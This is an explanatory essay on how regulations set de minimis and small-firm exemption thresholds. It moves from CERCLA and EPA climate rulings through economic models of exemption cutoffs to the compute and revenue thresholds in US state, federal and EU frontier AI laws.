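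EPA's guidance sets no fixed percentage for these settlements and leaves the cutoff to be decided site by site. Cutoffs have typically fallen between about 0.2% and 2% of the waste. The toxicity condition addresses a problem that market share did not raise in the DES cases, because every company's pills were equally dangerous. At a waste site, one drum of a potent poison can cost more to clean up than fifty drums of oily water.

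In 2002 Congress went further for the smallest contributors. Section 107(o) removes liability at sites on the national priority list for anyone who sent less than 110 gallons of liquid (two standard drums) or 200 pounds of solid material containing hazardous substances, if they sent at least some of it before April 2001. The two provisions can treat similar companies very differently.

| Company | Waste sent | Total at the site | Share | Result |
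|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print shop | 100 gallons | 5,000 gallons | 2% | Exempt under section 107(o) |
| Paint maker | 50,000 gallons | 10 million gallons | 0.5% | May settle under section 122(g), but pays |

The print shop has four times the paint maker's share but owes nothing, because the provisions serve different purposes. EPA needs to know everyone's share to divide a bill, which may take years of searching old records. The absolute test spares a small business that process, because the owner only has to know how many drums the business sent.

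An absolute threshold can still fail if enough people fall below it. A thousand businesses that each sent 100 gallons would together have sent 100,000 gallons. Congress therefore let EPA consider small contributions together. The exemption does not apply if the government determines that the material has contributed significantly to the cost of the clean-up, "either individually or in the aggregate".

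### The one percent problem

Companies and governments often ask to be exempted from a regulation because they cause only a very small part of the problem. *The One Percent Problem* (Stack and Vandenbergh, 2011) gave a name to the risk of accepting this argument too often. Stack and Vandenbergh do not think the argument is always bad, because exempting small contributors can be efficient. But if a problem can be solved only by regulating them, accepting the argument each time someone makes it defeats the regulation.

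Which of these happens depends on how the harm is distributed. Suppose a regulator exempts every source responsible for less than 1% of some pollution. The table shows two industries with 220 sources each.

| | 20 large sources | 200 small sources | Harm exempted by a 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry A | 4.9% each, 98% in total | 0.01% each, 2% in total | 2% |
| Industry B | 2% each, 40% in total | 0.3% each, 60% in total | 60% |

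In industry A, the regulator can exempt 200 small sources and still cover 98% of the pollution. If each inspection costs the same, the exemption saves about 91% of the inspection budget. In industry B, the same cutoff saves the same amount of money but leaves most of the pollution unregulated, even though each small source causes only 0.3% of the total.

The exempt share of the harm, E, is the sum of the shares of all the sources below the cutoff. If the government wants to cut the total by a proportion R and can require cuts only from the sources it regulates, those sources must cut their own emissions by

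R/(1 − E).

In industry B, E is 0.6, so the 20 large sources would have to cut their emissions by 75% to achieve a 30% overall reduction. A 50% overall reduction would require a 125% cut, which is impossible because even closing all 20 would remove only 40% of the pollution. In industry A, the large sources could achieve a 50% overall reduction by cutting their emissions by about 51%.

Stack and Vandenbergh think that people accept one percent arguments too readily because they are biased towards discounting or ignoring small values. People's reaction probably also depends on how the quantity is stated. In *The 1% fallacy*, an article for the Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a British organisation that supports climate action, Redmond-King puts the UK's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 at around 0.8% of the world total, or some 370 million tonnes. The same emissions sound negligible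 as a percentage and enormous in tonnes. Neither figure shows whether reducing them would be worthwhile, because a tonne does the same damage to the climate whether it comes from a small emitter or a large one.

Climate change is Stack and Vandenbergh's main example, because almost any source of carbon looks small beside global emissions. Their remedies target the US Congress, which was passing laws and spending money without calculating the resulting emissions. They would require Congress to disclose the emissions its legislation would cause, as federal agencies and many industrial plants already had to do for their own activities. As a last resort, they propose a carbon version of "pay-as-you-go", the budget rule that requires Congress to offset new costs. If a highway bill would add two million tonnes, its sponsors would have to find equal reductions elsewhere, and could no longer avoid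 this by arguing that the amount is a tiny share of the total. But someone would have to estimate the emissions from every bill, and avoiding such work is one reason people want exemptions.

International trade law has a more direct remedy, a limit on the combined share of everyone below the threshold. Under the World Trade Organization's Anti-Dumping Agreement, a government may impose extra duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, but it must normally drop the case against a country that supplies less than 3% of imports of the product. This exemption does not apply if the countries below 3% together supply more than 7%. A similar condition would keep the exemption in industry A and remove it in industry B.

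Countries that each emit around 1% of the world's carbon dioxide together emit a large share of it. Redmond-King reports that newspapers in 27 of these countries had published more than 200 articles arguing that their own country was too small to matter to climate change. Those 27 countries together produced more than 21% of global carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, more than the United States and India combined. Skeptical Science, a website that answers common arguments against climate science, puts the share for all countries that emit around 1% each at about 30%.

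A country's share also depends on which emissions we count. The UK's territorial greenhouse gas emissions were 0.71% of the world total in 2023. Counting everything its residents consumed, including imported goods, Redmond-King puts the share at 1.3%. A 1% cutoff would therefore exempt the UK if it were based on territorial emissions, but not if it were based on consumption.

### Are emissions from American cars trivial?

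US lawyers have argued about small shares of greenhouse gas emissions for more than twenty years, mostly over section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act. This section requires EPA to regulate pollutants from new vehicles if, in its judgement, they cause or contribute to air pollution that may endanger public health or welfare. The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* separates this into two findings, that the pollution is dangerous and that the emissions contribute to it. EPA does not have to find that vehicles could cause the danger by themselves.

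In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended its refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. It argued, among other things, that Massachusetts had no right to sue because regulation would make too little difference to global warming. The Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4. The majority noted that US vehicles produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide and that regulators rarely solve a large problem in a single step. Chief Justice Roberts replied in dissent that the case concerned only new vehicles, which produced a fraction of that 6%. The Court also held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Clean Air Act, and EPA then had to decide whether they were dangerous.

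In its 2009 endangerment finding, EPA concluded that greenhouse gas emissions from new motor vehicles contribute to pollution that endangers public health and welfare. It estimated that the vehicles covered by section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act produced about 23% of US greenhouse gas emissions and 4% of the world's. EPA anticipated the objection that a source with a small share is too small to regulate. It reasoned that no single type of source dominates emissions worldwide, so each type could look negligible even though some were important. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in 2012.

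The Clean Air Act's rules for factories and power plants apply to types of plant that contribute "significantly" to dangerous pollution, a word that section 202(a), which covers vehicles, does not use. In January 2021, the Trump administration's EPA decided that any type of plant producing 3% or less of US greenhouse gases would automatically count as insignificant. The Biden administration asked the D.C. Circuit to cancel the rule because EPA had not let the public comment on the threshold, and the court cancelled it that April.

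Trump's second administration has gone much further. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), published on 18 February, withdrew the 2009 finding for vehicles and repealed all the greenhouse gas standards that depended on it. Its main argument is that section 202(a) never gave EPA the power to set such standards. Taft's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*, a law firm's briefing, explains that EPA now reads the section as covering only pollution that harms people "through local or regional exposure". That reading would cover city smog but not carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet and harms people through a long chain of causes.

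EPA supported this reading with a de minimis argument. It used global temperature and sea level as stand-ins for harm to health and welfare, and concluded that even eliminating greenhouse gas emissions from US vehicles would have no more than a "de minimis impact" on either. Another law firm's summary, Beveridge & Diamond's *EPA Strikes at the Roots of Federal GHG Regulations, Rescinds Endangerment Finding*, says EPA treats this as further evidence that it lacks authority. EPA also says that keeping the standards would be unreasonable "given their futility and the immense burdens" they impose.

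*D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post supporting the repeal on Watts Up With That?, a blog sceptical of climate policy, argues that 0.007 °C of avoided warming and 0.7 cm of avoided sea-level rise are indisputably de minimis and probably too small to detect.

The futility argument is weaker than it looks because it measures vehicles' contribution against the temperature of the whole planet, and almost any single industry in one country would look trivial by that standard. An agency that accepted the argument for cars would find it hard to reject for steel, cement or aviation. EPA's wording also combines the size of the benefit with the size of the burden. The court in *Alabama Power* kept these separate, and an expensive rule with a small benefit does not fit the implied de minimis exemption. However, EPA does not need that exemption if the courts accept its main reading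 of section 202(a), because it would then have no power to set the standards at all.

Critics have attacked both EPA's reasoning and how the agency reached it. Jody Freeman, who directs Harvard Law School's environmental law programme and advised the Obama White House on climate, told CNN that the administration was largely repeating arguments that lost at the Supreme Court in 2007. But all five justices in the 2007 majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain (Nilsen 2026, *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*). In April 2026, 16 health and environmental groups asked EPA to reconsider, calling its claims of futility incorrect and unsupported.

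In July most of the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for 30 days. In their motion, which Menton (2026) quotes mockingly in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they say that EPA replaced its futility analysis between the proposal and the final rule. The proposal relied on a draft report by a group of climate sceptics. The final rule used a new analysis with methods and data that, the challengers say, EPA had never shown to the public. If they are right, the court could send the futility analysis back to EPA without deciding how small a contribution must be to count as trivial.

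The litigation over the repeal has moved slowly, and the repeal remains in force for now. Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding* describes two main challenges, one by 17 health and environmental organisations and another by a coalition that includes 24 states. By mid-August the court had set no timetable for written arguments on the substance. *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 the court refused a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal while their challenge continues.

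A similar dispute has begun over power plants. In 2025, EPA proposed repealing their greenhouse gas limits, arguing in part that US plants' share of world emissions, about 3%, was not significant. It has since repealed the limits, and *Blue States Fight EPA Rollback Of Power Plant Climate Rules* (Setty, 2026) reports that a coalition led by New York challenged the repeal on 1 October.

### One percent of a standard, or a billion tonnes

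EPA has also used a 1% threshold designed to catch small contributors. The Clean Air Act forbids pollution from one state that contributes significantly to another state's failure to meet a national air-quality standard. In a 2011 rule, EPA first excluded any upwind state that added less than 1% of the standard to the pollution in downwind areas with bad air. The Supreme Court upheld EPA's overall approach 6–2 in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014).

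Although EPA states this threshold as a percentage, it is an absolute measure. The ozone standard in that rule was 80 parts per billion (ppb), so a state reached the threshold by adding 0.8 ppb, whatever other states did. Suppose a city has 90 ppb of ozone and twelve upwind states each add 0.9 ppb. Together they add 10.8 ppb, and without them the city would meet the standard. A 1% threshold covers all twelve states, but a 3% threshold (2.4 ppb) would exempt them all and leave the city to get the whole reduction from local sources.

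For each state above the threshold, EPA required the reductions that the state's power plants could make at or below a set price per ton, rather than cuts in proportion to the state's contribution. A state whose plants had already installed the cheaper controls had less left to do. EPA therefore used the threshold to choose which states to examine, and the cost of controls to set how much each had to cut. This made a low threshold easier to defend, since a small contributor without affordable reductions would not face a large bill. The Court added that EPA may not push a state's contribution below the 1% threshold, so the threshold also limits how much a covered state must cut.

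In 2024 Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" laws, modelled on CERCLA, to make fossil-fuel companies pay for climate damage and adaptation. The laws set an absolute threshold, applying only to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions over a set period (1995 to 2024 in Vermont). The federal government sued both states in May 2025 to block the laws.

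The world emitted more than 900 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels over the thirty years Vermont's law covers, so the billion-tonne threshold is only about 0.1% of the total. A company responsible for emissions at RWE's 2013 rate would pass it in about six years. If the two states had used a 1% cutoff instead, they would have exempted many companies responsible for several billion tonnes each.

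Exempting smaller companies does less damage to a law that raises money than to one that limits pollution. New York wants to collect $75 billion and divides that sum among the companies above the threshold according to their emissions. If the exempt companies had produced 20% of the industry's emissions, the others would pay 25% more than if everyone contributed, and the state would still get the full $75 billion. A regulator trying to reduce emissions could also ask the large companies to make up the difference, but only until their own emissions reached zero.

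## How do economists decide where an exemption should stop?

A cutoff of 1% or 3% is a round number, and nothing in the harm itself makes it better than 2%. Economists would derive the number by comparing what a duty costs with the harm it prevents. On their account, a government should cover a firm when

r × H > C + E,

where H is the harm the firm can be expected to cause in a year without the duty, r is the proportion by which the duty would reduce it, C is the firm's cost of complying and E is the government's cost of enforcing. Dividing both sides by r gives the threshold, (C + E)/r. If a duty costs $1 million a year, cuts expected harm by 40% and costs almost nothing to enforce, it is worth imposing on any firm whose expected harm exceeds $2.5 million.

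Enforcement usually costs less than compliance. Bradford cites an estimate from 2000 that complying with US federal regulation cost $758 billion, while agencies spent $18.8 billion on enforcement. But Legal Planet (2021), an environmental law blog, points out that small firms are harder to police and comply less. If enforcement costs $200,000 per firm, the threshold in the example rises to $3 million. If only half the firms then obey, the harm prevented and the compliance costs both halve, but the government still pays for every inspection, so the threshold rises to $3.5 million.

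Exemptions cost money too. Bradford (2004) argues in a separate article, *The Cost of Regulatory Exemptions*, that a firm should be exempt only if the duty costs more than the harm it prevents plus the cost of the exemption itself. Someone has to draft the exemption, firms have to find out whether they qualify, inspectors have to check those that claim to, and some firms will rearrange their business to qualify. If all this costs $100,000 per exempt firm, then (ignoring enforcement again) the exemption in the example should stop at $2.25 million of expected harm instead of $2.5 million. If it costs enough, there should be no exemption.

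### Fixed costs and the smallest firms

The condition favours small firms only because part of the cost of complying is fixed. Suppose a duty costs each firm $50,000 a year plus $2 for every unit it makes, and prevents $7 of harm per unit. Each unit yields a net benefit of $5, so a firm must make 10,000 units a year for the benefits to cover the fixed cost. Without that cost, the duty would be worthwhile for a firm of any size. Doing little harm is therefore no reason to exempt a small firm if its compliance costs are proportionately low.

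Most studies find that small firms pay proportionately more to comply with regulation. Crain and Hopkins, whom Bradford cites, estimated that US firms with fewer than 20 employees spent $6,975 per employee on federal rules in 2000, 60% more than larger firms. Such figures are rough, because firms that report their own costs have a political motive to exaggerate them, and existing exemptions keep small firms' measured costs below what full compliance would cost.

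Richard Pierce, an American law professor, opposes special treatment for small firms. He argues that they commit a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation is meant to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Bradford replies that even if small firms do more harm, this would lower the exemption threshold without removing it. He also considers the opposite view, that big companies do disproportionate harm, which he attributes to Ralph Nader and other populists. The table applies simple formulas like Bradford's to a duty that costs every firm $50,000 and prevents $200,000 of harm at a firm making 40,000 units.

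| How the harm prevented grows with the firm | Harm prevented at 10,000 units | Exemption should stop at |
|---|---|---|
| With the square root of size (Pierce) | $100,000 | 2,500 units |
| In proportion to size | $50,000 | 10,000 units |
| With the square of size (Nader) | $12,500 | 20,000 units |

Bradford is right that some exemption is justified under all three assumptions, at least before we count the cost of administering it. But if Pierce is right about the facts, a legislature that assumes harm is proportional to size will set the threshold four times as high as it should be. It would then exempt firms whose preventable harm is up to twice the cost of the duty.

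Bradford's reply also assumes that the harm a duty can prevent shrinks towards zero as the firm does. That is true of a factory, which emits nothing if it makes nothing, but not necessarily of a laboratory that handles one dangerous virus.

### A small firm that could cause a catastrophe

A company with ten employees and a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected harm of $10 million a year. If a $1 million duty would prevent 40% of that harm, or $4 million, the duty should apply to the company, even though almost any test based on staff or sales would exempt it.

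The answer depends heavily on the probability, which is a guess.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected harm | Harm the duty prevents | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $40 million | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $4 million | Yes |
| 1 in 40,000 | $2.5 million | $1 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $400,000 | No |

Regulators won't be able to tell from experience which row is right. A hundred companies with a 1-in-10,000 risk would cause about one disaster a century, so a regulator would learn very little from ten years without one. The 40% is also a guess, and if the duty cut the risk by less than 10%, it would not be worth $1 million even for a company with a 1-in-10,000 risk.

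Uncertainty about the probability favours covering the company, though, because the high guess dominates the average. A regulator who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million should use the average, about 1 in 2,000, which makes the expected harm about $50 million. But the same reasoning lets anyone who can get a frightening number taken seriously justify almost any duty. The regulator therefore needs evidence for the high figure, such as a demonstrated way for the accident to happen.

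Making a company pay after a disaster gives it too little reason to prevent one if the damage could exceed its assets. A company with $5 million in assets can lose only $5 million, however much damage it does. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, its expected liability is $500 a year, and no firm would spend $1 million to reduce that. Kaplow notes that economists routinely cite this problem as a reason to regulate, yet the firms it affects most are often exempt. He cites Ringleb and Wiggins, who found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries where firms could be sued for the harm.

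### When firms can choose their size

The calculations so far treat each firm's size as fixed, but a firm just above a threshold can shrink, and a new one can stay below it.

*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985), an early formal treatment, modeled regulation as a tax on harmful activity that costs money to collect. Brock and Evans found that when compliance costs larger firms less relative to their size, lighter rules for small firms can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. This result holds only in certain circumstances. Kaplow also objects that in their model the government can observe each firm's efficiency. Real regulators observe output or staff numbers, which firms can adjust.

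In Kaplow's model, the regulator sees only output and exempts every firm at or below a chosen level. Regulation reduces the harm from each unit of output but does not eliminate it. The most efficient firms stay large and comply, a middle group produces exactly at the exemption level, and the least efficient firms produce less.

Suppose a firm would be equally well off staying large or shrinking to the exempt level. If it stays large, it makes 1,000 regulated units that each do $6 of harm, for a total of $6,000. Unregulated units do $10 of harm each, so shrinking to an exempt level of 500 units would reduce the total to $5,000, while shrinking to 700 would raise it to $7,000. The firm's savings on compliance would equal the profit it gives up by shrinking, so everyone else is affected only by the change in harm. Shrinking to avoid a rule can therefore benefit society, contrary to the usual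 complaint about exemptions.

Kaplow also shows that high compliance costs do not necessarily justify a more generous exemption, and that the best exemption can be zero however high those costs are. For example, a workshop might make $30,000 a year in profit and do $80,000 of damage. Complying with a duty would cost it $40,000 and prevent only $10,000 of the damage, so it should be exempt under the basic condition. But if the government imposed the duty, the workshop would close, which would spare its neighbours $80,000 of damage at a loss to its owner of $30,000.

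Bradford argues that the relevant cost is that of the firm's cheapest response to the rule, which may be to close or merge. In his example, five small firms would each pay 100 to comply with a rule that prevents 90 of harm at each firm. On those figures alone, exempting all five seems justified. But the firms could merge for 50 and then comply for 350, a total of 400, and the rule would prevent 450 of harm. Exempting them would preserve five firms that are too small to operate safely at a reasonable cost.

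Closing the workshop, however, helps only if its customers don't turn to another one that is just as dirty, and Kaplow deliberately leaves out competition policy, a common reason for exempting small firms. His warning that exemptions attract harmful activity does have some support. Becker and Henderson, whom both he and Bradford cite, found evidence that US air-quality rules encouraged the growth of small, dirty plants that inspectors rarely visited. Even if a legislature adds up the harm from every source below a threshold before passing the law, it may therefore underestimate the harm afterwards.

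### Evidence from France and California

Economists call the clustering of firms just below a threshold bunching. The best-known study, *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016), examined French firms from 1995 to 2007. A French firm with 50 or more workers must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In 2000, far fewer manufacturers had exactly 50 workers than had 49.

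To estimate the cost of these duties, Garicano and colleagues used the fact that firm sizes follow a power law, which means that larger firms are rarer and that their numbers fall in close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. The French data show too many firms just below 50 workers and too few just above, and beyond that gap the line continues at a lower level. From the size of these departures, the researchers calculated that the duties cost firms the same amount as a 2.3% tax on labour would.

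Garicano and colleagues put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most of the larger figure comes from unemployment, because French wages don't fall enough to offset the cost of the duties. Workers lose most, while small firms gain because they pay lower wages without bearing the duties. The total is sensitive to the model, and an earlier version gave less than 1% with flexible wages and more than 5% with rigid ones. The model also leaves out whatever workers gain from works councils and safer workplaces. The evidence that firms bunch at 49 employees is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 3.4% loss.

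California's carbon market sets its threshold by the harm itself. Firms that emit at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, must hold permits for their emissions. Oumarou (2024), in *Size-Dependent Exemptions in Cap-and-Trade and Aggregate Productivity*, used the state's emissions reports from 2008 to 2021 and found that, on average, about 40% of firms were below the threshold but produced only 1.12% of the emissions.

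Oumarou compared the distribution of firms' emissions in 2011, before the market began, with the distribution in 2013. The number of firms just under 25,000 tonnes had risen, but the increase disappeared when he left out firms that had entered since 2011. He suggests that new firms can choose their equipment with the threshold in mind, while existing ones would have to replace theirs. The evidence is weaker than in France. A statistical test detected a break at the threshold in four of the nine years from 2013 to 2021, and two of those four results were significant only at the lenient 10% level.

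He then built a model of the state's economy and removed the exemption while holding total emissions constant. He reports a productivity gain of 0.2% in the abstract but 0.02% in the results table and discussion. The model also puts only 3.7% of firms below the threshold and 6.5% at it, far from the 40% in the data. Basing a policy on either productivity figure would be unwise, though both suggest that the exemption does little economic damage.

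When firms bunch just below a threshold, what they give up matters as much as how many do it. A Californian plant that cuts its emissions from 26,000 tonnes to 24,900 avoids the permit rules by polluting less, which is what the rules are meant to achieve. A French firm that stops hiring at 49 employees avoids having a works council, but the law was never meant to reduce employment.

### Softening the cliff

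Firms bunch just below a threshold because crossing it triggers the full cost at once. Critics call this a cliff. If a 50th worker triggers $100,000 of yearly duties and each extra worker brings in $20,000 of profit, a firm with 49 workers must hire at least six more people to gain from growing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports the same worry about the state's thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue.

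Graduated duties replace one large step with several small ones. In an example from Bradford, every new building would need Braille signs, medium-sized buildings would also need flashing alarms, and only large ones would need accessible lifts. Each tier has a fixed cost, so even the signs may not be worthwhile in the smallest buildings, but the full exemption can stop at a much smaller size than if buildings had to have all three features or none. Graduated duties can still slow firms' growth. Portugal's labour laws have many thresholds, and Braguinsky, Branstetter and Regateiro, whom Kaplow quotes, suggest that growth there slows gradually as small costs accumulate. Adding more thresholds may make the damage harder to see without reducing it much.

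A charge is easier to phase in above an exemption threshold than a duty is. Garicano and colleagues describe the US penalty on firms with more than 50 full-time employees that offer no health insurance. The penalty is $2,000 per employee, but the first 30 don't count, so a firm with 51 pays $42,000 instead of $102,000. If the first 50 didn't count, it would pay $2,000, and the jump at the threshold would almost disappear. A duty such as writing a safety plan can't be phased in this way, because a firm can't usefully write only a small part of the plan.

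Kaplow would go further and tax each unit of output according to the harm it does, with a lower rate for regulated firms than for exempt ones. In his model this produces the ideal result, even if firms choose for themselves whether to be regulated. But the government would have to know the harm per unit, and a tax on a possible catastrophe would depend on the same guessed probability as before.

Phase-ins give a firm time, perhaps two years, between crossing the threshold and taking on the duties. This helps a firm that needs to hire specialists or install equipment. But the firm still faces the same jump in duties later, and its harm goes unregulated in the meantime. That delay may be tolerable for a small factory's smoke, but a firm that could cause a disaster could do so in the first month.

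Averaging over several years stops a firm from moving in and out of a law because of one unusual year. With a threshold of 50 workers and a three-year average, a firm with 45, 46 and then 56 workers averages 49 and stays exempt. Averaging also gives firms less reason to cut staff briefly before the count. But the average lags behind fast growth. A firm that grows from 20 to 40 to 80 workers averages about 47, so it is still exempt with 80 workers.

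Another approach is to impose cheap duties on everyone or nearly everyone and costly duties on a few. Some AI laws already have such tiers. Suppose that registering with a regulator and reporting accidents costs $20,000 a year and cuts expected harm by 10%, while the full set of duties costs $1 million a year and cuts it by 40%. The cheap duties are worthwhile when expected harm exceeds $200,000 a year. The remaining duties cost another $980,000 and prevent another 30% of the harm, so they are worthwhile only when expected harm exceeds about $3.3 million a year.

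| Firm's expected harm | Net gain from cheap duties | Net gain from full duties | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | –$10,000 | –$960,000 | Exempt |
| $1 million | $80,000 | –$600,000 | Cheap duties |
| $10 million | $980,000 | $3 million | Full duties |

If the full duties were the only option, the exemption would have stopped at $2.5 million. Adding the cheap tier puts the threshold for full exemption far below that and somewhat raises the threshold for the full duties. The 10% understates the value of the reports if they also expose firms that the regulator has misjudged.

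Instead of setting a fixed threshold, a regulator could grant exemptions case by case. Earnhart, Jacobson and colleagues, in *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation*, show in a theoretical model that this can improve on an inflexible rule, and may even reduce pollution, by leaving more of the clean-up to firms that can do it cheaply. Their result requires a regulator that is fully informed, free of outside constraints and acting for the public good, and a regulator that knew that much about every firm would hardly need a threshold.

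## Which developers do AI laws exempt now?

Legislators know far less about each AI developer than that ideal regulator would, and they have mostly settled for fixed thresholds. California, New York and Illinois have enacted nearly the same two thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it trains a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. It is a large frontier developer, with more duties, if it and its affiliates also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The definitions match almost word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute in an online collection of AI laws.

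The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep the compute threshold and replace the $500 million test. The European Union sets its main compute threshold ten times lower and has no financial test for models.

| Instrument | Status | Compute line | Financial or user line | What developers below the line still owe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year | Below the revenue line: release reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection. Below the compute line: nothing |
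| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California | Below the revenue line: release and incident reports. Below the compute line: nothing |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
| US, FRONTIER Act | House bill, July 2026 | 10^26 | Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Below the large tier: release and incident reports. Below the compute line: nothing |
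| EU, AI Act | In force, amended July 2026 | 10^25 for systemic-risk models | None for models; staff and financial limits for lighter paperwork | Below the compute line: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 for safety duties | Sales and user numbers decide whether a foreign firm needs a local representative | Below the compute line: notices to users and labels on AI-generated content |

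The 10^26 figure goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### What smaller frontier developers owe in the three states

Most companies that work with AI fall outside the state laws, however large they are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or license other firms' models, or build applications on them. A bank with 100,000 employees that runs its call centre on a rented model has no duties under that law. A start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly is probably outside too, because the Californian and New York definitions depend on how much computing power the developer itself used.

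The more interesting group is the developers above 10^26 operations and below $500 million. People often describe them as exempt, but in all three states they have to do several things:

- When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a short report giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions, along with a way to contact them.
- They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models.
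- They must report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

California and Illinois also forbid them to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York and Illinois require them to register and pay for oversight, and Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit from 2028.

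The basic duties do little to reveal whether a smaller developer's model is dangerous. The developer has to list the model's languages in its release report, but it doesn't have to test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it can complete the report truthfully without doing so. If it never releases the model, it doesn't have to publish a report.

Incident reports should be more informative, but the state definitions are narrow. The theft of a frontier model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A laboratory with $200 million in revenue could lose its best model to thieves and have no duty under this provision to report the theft until someone was hurt.

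In all three statutes, the civil penalties for failing to publish a report, hiding an incident or misleading the public apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that ignores these duties breaks the law but risks no fine under those clauses. It isn't clear whether California's attorney general could rely on a more general statute, such as the state's ban on unlawful business practices. California's whistleblower rules are an exception, because an employee can sue a frontier developer of any size and recover legal fees. A regulator can learn from the reports of firms in a lighter tier that it misjudged which ones are harmless, but only if those firms file them.

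New York has one exemption that does not depend on size. It covers the state's accredited colleges and universities, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models, and Empire AI, a computing consortium for the state's research institutions. Any of them could train a model with 10^27 operations for academic research and have no duties under the law.

California's legislature seems to have regarded the exemptions in SB 53 as provisional. In the law's findings, it gave "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim, but it also accepted that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

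### How revenue replaced the cost of training

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, as a less strict successor.

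An earlier version of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it to $500 million before passing the bill. As a result, a frontier developer with $300 million in revenue has only the basic duties instead of the full set. The law applies only to developers that meet its compute threshold, whatever their revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law's layered definitions as a way to single out the developers of the most advanced and resource-intensive models.

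Like SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act initially used training costs to decide which developers it covered. The version the legislature first passed defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models, according to a comparison on JD Supra, which republishes law firms' briefings. A model made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, could also count as a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

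Governor Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the deal replaced the cost thresholds with the $500 million revenue test and set up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

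Morrison Foerster says the amendment narrowed the group of large developers. It probably did, but it could also bring some companies in. A start-up that had spent $300 million on computing for a frontier model and earned $40 million a year would have been a large developer under the first version, but would not be one now. A retailer with $10 billion in revenue that trained a frontier model for $80 million would be a large developer only under the amended version.

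Dropping the distillation clause may matter too. Suppose a company that had already spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models spent another $6 million copying the abilities of a rival's leading model. The copy could have counted as a frontier model under the original Act, but under the amended one it counts only if its training takes more than 10^26 operations. That is far more than $6 million would buy at the prices legislators assumed when they treated $100 million as the cost of a frontier model.

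Illinois copied the Californian thresholds in a law that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, the National Law Review reports. A developer that operates in all three states can now work out its status once, but if $500 million is the wrong figure, all three states will have made the same mistake.

### The federal bill's tests of revenue and spending

Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act has three tiers. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. These dollar figures all include affiliates, so a company can't avoid a tier by moving its research into a subsidiary.

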